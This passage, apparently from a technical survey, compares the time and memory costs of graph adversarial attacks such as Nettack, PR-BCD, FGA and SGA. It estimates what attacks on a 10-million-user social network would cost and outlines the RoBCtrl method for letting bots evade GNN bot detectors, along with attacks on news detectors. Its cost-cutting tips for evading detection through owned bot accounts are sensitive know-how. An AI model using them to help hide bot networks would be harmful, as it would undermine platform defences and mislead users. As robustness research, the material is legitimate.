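| GOttack | 154 s | 554 s | 615 s |
| PR-BCD | 174 s | 173 s | 13 s |
| Nettack | 424 s | 1,754 s | 1,256 s |
| PGD | 4,115 s | 3,689 s | out of memory |

Nettack and FGA take longer as the budget grows because they repeat the search for each flip. PR-BCD takes the same time for one flip as for five because it runs a fixed number of epochs. That makes it a poor choice on a small graph. On Cora with one flip, PR-BCD took 159 seconds for 50 targets and Nettack took 20.

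On ogbn-arxiv the order reverses, and PR-BCD is about 95 times faster than Nettack. Testing 1,000 nodes with one edge flip each would take about two weeks with Nettack, under four hours with PR-BCD and about nine minutes with SGA.

FGA's times follow the formula almost exactly. PubMed has 53 times as many node pairs as Cora, and one flip took 52 times as long. At that rate a flip on ogbn-arxiv would take about 21 seconds, which is perfectly practical, so memory is the only thing that rules FGA out there. (In their conclusion Ngo and colleagues nevertheless call both PR-BCD and FGA scalable options.)

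Nettack takes 6.5 seconds to choose a flip on PubMed and 894 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, an increase of about 137-fold, although the number of candidates grows only about ninefold. Larger two-hop neighbourhoods could account for some of this, but they are probably not the main cause. If they were, the time should vary widely between targets, and its standard deviation on ogbn-arxiv was only 8 seconds. The software probably accounts for much of the time, and a better implementation might be much faster. An ordinary target on ogbn-arxiv requires roughly 32 million small updates per flip, which should not take a modern processor 15 minutes.

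The benchmark's software would also have far exceeded the time limit. On ogbn-arxiv, Nettack spends 362 seconds on preparation, such as normalising the adjacency matrix, before its first flip. If each flip then takes 894 seconds, preparation and five flips take about 80 minutes per target, or about 200 hours for the benchmark's 150 targets.

Published speedups also depend on which steps are timed. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li and colleagues report that SGA was up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack for direct attacks on PubMed, and up to 5,753 times faster for attacks through neighbours. In the benchmark, SGA was 23 times faster for direct attacks with one flip and 89 times faster with five. SGA spends most of its time there extracting the subgraph, about a third of a second per target. Choosing the flip takes 0.003 seconds, roughly 2,000 times less than Nettack's 6.5 seconds.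 Whether the timing includes extraction may therefore explain much of the gap between the published and benchmark speedups.

### Measured memory

Geisler and colleagues measured PR-BCD's peak GPU memory and time per epoch for global attacks on a GCN and single-target attacks on PPRGo.

| Attack | Block size | Memory | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, PubMed | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
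| Global, ogbn-arxiv | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |
| One target, ogbn-products | 20,000 | 6.07 GB | 3.26 s |
| One target, Papers100M | 2,500 | 2.81 GB | 14.82 s |

On ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD needs less than a two-hundredth of the memory estimated for PGD. Storing a candidate pair takes 20 bytes, but dividing the total memory by the block size gives 350 to 430 bytes per pair in the two global attacks, because the total includes the model's intermediate results.

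At these speeds, 500 epochs on ogbn-arxiv would take 13 minutes. In the main text of the same paper, Geisler and colleagues report that training the model and running the attack together took less than two minutes. They explain that the slower figures include preparation and clean-up, but a sixfold difference seems large for those steps to account for. A reader planning an experiment should probably allow for the longer time.

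The Papers100M attack used 30 epochs, or about seven minutes per target. It used less graphics memory than the 32 GB the graph takes up, so most of the graph must be kept in main memory or on disk. Each epoch took longer than on ogbn-products, although the block was eight times smaller. In theory, the time and memory needed to attack PPRGo do not depend on the size of the graph, but fetching PageRank scores from a very large table may take time in practice.

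The memory figures from the 2026 benchmark are much less useful. Ngo and colleagues list FGA at 329 MB on PubMed, but the dense matrix alone takes 1.56 GB, and even at one byte per entry it would take 389 MB. They list almost the same figure, 331 MB, for Cora, which has about a seventh of the nodes. These figures cannot be the full memory of an attack that holds a dense matrix. Their FGA figure for ogbn-arxiv, more than 100 GB, fits the calculated size of the matrix.

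Defences have similar limits. SVD-GCN needs memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes, so its published form could not run on a network of millions of users. Ngo and colleagues found that training GNNGuard on PubMed took 4 seconds, while RUNG took 4,265 seconds and another recent defence, GCORN, took 4,605. A platform may have to choose from the few defences it has the time and memory to run.

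### Direct attacks don't need a dense matrix

A direct attack on one node has only n − 1 possible flips, so it needs gradients for only those node pairs. On ogbn-arxiv, storing the 169,342 candidates in both directions would take about 7 MB on top of the 23 MB for the graph.

FGA's memory problem in the benchmark comes from its implementation. A version that stored the real edges and the target's candidate edges, as PR-BCD does in a targeted attack, could run on ogbn-arxiv, although the GCN would still need memory for its intermediate results.

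However, the candidates must be in the sparse list. Li and colleagues point out that GradArgmax, a 2018 attack closely related to FGA, stored only existing edges. It therefore had no gradients for absent edges and could only delete edges.

The unlimited version of FGA can't avoid the problem this way, so on a large graph the attacker would have to sample the candidates or process them in parts.

### A network of 10 million users

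Most of the large graphs in this literature are citation or shopping networks. None of the times above come from a network of user accounts, so the time and memory needed on a social platform have to be estimated.

Suppose a network has 10 million users with 100 links each. Its dense adjacency matrix has 10¹⁴ entries and takes 400 TB. A sparse list that stores each of the 500 million links in both directions takes 20 GB, which fits in the main memory of an ordinary server.

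PGD and dense FGA are infeasible on graphs of that size. If an attack needs about ten times as much memory as its matrix takes up, as on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, PGD would need several petabytes.

A global PR-BCD attack with a budget of 5% of the links would make 25 million flips and need a block of at least 50 million pairs, which would use about 20 GB at 400 bytes per pair. The GCN itself would need far more memory. Geisler and colleagues report that a three-layer GCN takes roughly 30 GB to train on ogbn-products. This social network has four times as many nodes and eight times as many edges, so the model would need 120 to 240 GB if memory grows in proportion.

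The attack on ogbn-products already needed checkpointing, which saves memory but takes longer because it discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later. Checkpointing could help here too, but each epoch would still cover only one in a million of the network's 50 trillion node pairs, and 400 epochs would cover at most 0.04%. Nobody has shown how well the attack works at that coverage, though on ogbn-products it covered about 0.1% of the pairs and still did a lot of damage.

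Nettack would have to score 10 million candidates per flip, each against a two-hop neighbourhood of about 10,000 users. Scaling the benchmark's 894 seconds by the number of candidates gives about 15 hours per flip, and scaling by the neighbourhood as well gives about a month. The lower figure may be closer if the software's overhead per candidate takes up most of the time, as it seems to on ogbn-arxiv. Either way, an attacker would need faster software or a way to skip most candidates, such as GOttack's filter.

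SGA would need only about 20 MB for the edges of a 10,000-user subgraph, but its shortlist saves less work on a bot detector than on a citation network. A detector has only two classes, and when the attack aims to get a bot classified as human, the rival class is every account labelled human. That is 86% of accounts in TwiBot-22, so SGA would start by computing gradients for about 8.6 million possible links for each target.

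Attacking PPRGo with PR-BCD should take no longer than it did on Papers100M, which has 11 times as many nodes as the platform's graph, so about seven minutes per target is a reasonable guess. This assumes that the platform uses PPRGo or a similar model and that the PageRank scores already exist.

### Hubs

Links in real social networks are spread much less evenly than in this one. Hubs matter most for SGA and Nettack, whose time and memory use depend on the two-hop neighbourhood. If one of a user's 100 friends is a celebrity with a million followers, the neighbourhood grows from about 10,000 users to about a million. Adding a third layer to the model has a similar effect. With 100 links each and little overlap between friends, three hops reach a million users even without hubs, and four hops reach the whole network.

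Geisler and colleagues ran SGA on ogbn-products, where the average node has about 50 links. SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory with three message-passing steps, and typically needed more than 32 GB with four.

In a GCN, most of this extra work has little effect on the prediction. A two-step route from the target t through a friend with degree d to a user v has weight

1 / (d × √(d(t) d(v)))

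If t and v each have 100 links, or 101 counting the self-loop, the weight is 1/(101d). The friend has about d neighbours, so the routes through that friend add up to about 1/101, or roughly 1%, whatever d is. The celebrity's million followers together therefore count for about as much as an ordinary user's 100 friends. An attacker could load a random sample of the followers and scale up their contribution with little loss of accuracy. Models that add up neighbours without this normalisation would not allow the same saving.

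### Which links an attacker controls

All these estimates assume the attacker can add or remove any link between the target and another node. The Nettack paper also describes a narrower rule, under which every changed link must touch one of the attacker's own nodes. Social platforms come close to enforcing this rule, because the owner of a fake account can make it follow someone but cannot create or end a friendship between two other users.

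In the eight-node graph, suppose the attacker owns accounts 6 and 7 and wants the model to mislabel node 0, which belongs to someone else. The attacker can't delete node 0's links to nodes 1 and 2 the way Nettack did, and linking both accounts to node 0 isn't enough. The label changes only after four added links, as in FGA's run, so the attacker would also need accounts 3 and 4.

Without deletions, the attacker can make at most one direct flip at each target per account it owns, because an account can link to a target only once. The restriction also removes most of the computing problem. An attacker with 1,000 bots and 100 targets has 100,000 possible links to choose from, out of the 50 trillion pairs in the 10-million-user network. A gradient attack could keep all 100,000 candidates in a few megabytes, so it would not need random blocks. The only large computation left is running a surrogate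 on the network.

An attacker who wants to protect a bot from detection has more freedom, because the target is the attacker's own account. The bot can follow any of the 10 million users and drop any of its own links. Whether a new link helps depends on the detector. A GCN that ignores the direction of links treats a bot that follows a human the same as a bot that a human follows. A detector that separates the two could give less weight to the links the bot makes by following others, which the attacker can add at will.

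### Attacks on bot and news detectors

Yang and colleagues built their 2025 attack, RoBCtrl, around these restrictions. The detector's weights are fixed, and the attacker can change only links between its own bots and other users. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Create three groups of bots: simple automated accounts, "cyborg" accounts with fuller profiles and more links, and "evolving" accounts that imitate real users. A diffusion model, the kind of model used to generate images, produces the evolving accounts by adding noise to real users' features and then removing it.
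2. Assign a separate learning agent to each group, with its own budget of links.
3. For each target, let every agent propose one of its bots to link to the target, and add one of the proposed links.
4. Check the target's label on a surrogate detector. The agents receive a reward of 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
5. Repeat until the agents' choices settle, and then use them to attack the network.

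Yang and colleagues report that the attack weakens GNN-based bot detectors. The attack has its own scaling problem because the agents' view of the network includes a summary of the whole altered graph, which changes with every new link. They reduce this problem by grouping similar network states, which they report shortens the time to a successful attack.

An attacker who cannot see a detector's weights can still train a surrogate and calculate its gradients, as in the 2026 benchmark. RoBCtrl also relies on a surrogate, so its paper's objection to gradient attacks, that a bot operator cannot see the detector's weights, is weaker than it looks. Comparing RoBCtrl with PR-BCD limited to the same 100,000 or so links would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything.

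Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see all posts, profiles and friendships on the platform, as well as some users' labels. This is hard to reconcile with their own objection that bot operators cannot access the entire network. For a real operator, collecting that data might be harder than any of the computing. They warn more convincingly that an attacker who repeatedly queries a live detector risks having the accounts suspended. This is a drawback for methods that need many model runs, such as brute force or genetic search, unless the attacker runs them on a surrogate.

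False news detectors that use a graph of posts and the accounts engaging with them have a similar weakness, because an attacker can add engagement from malicious accounts. According to *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025), earlier attacks usually targeted one post at a time and ignored how the target posts relate to one another. The researchers instead design attacks on groups of connected posts. A group attack can use one malicious account to affect several targets, whereas the direct attacks timed above start from scratch for each target.
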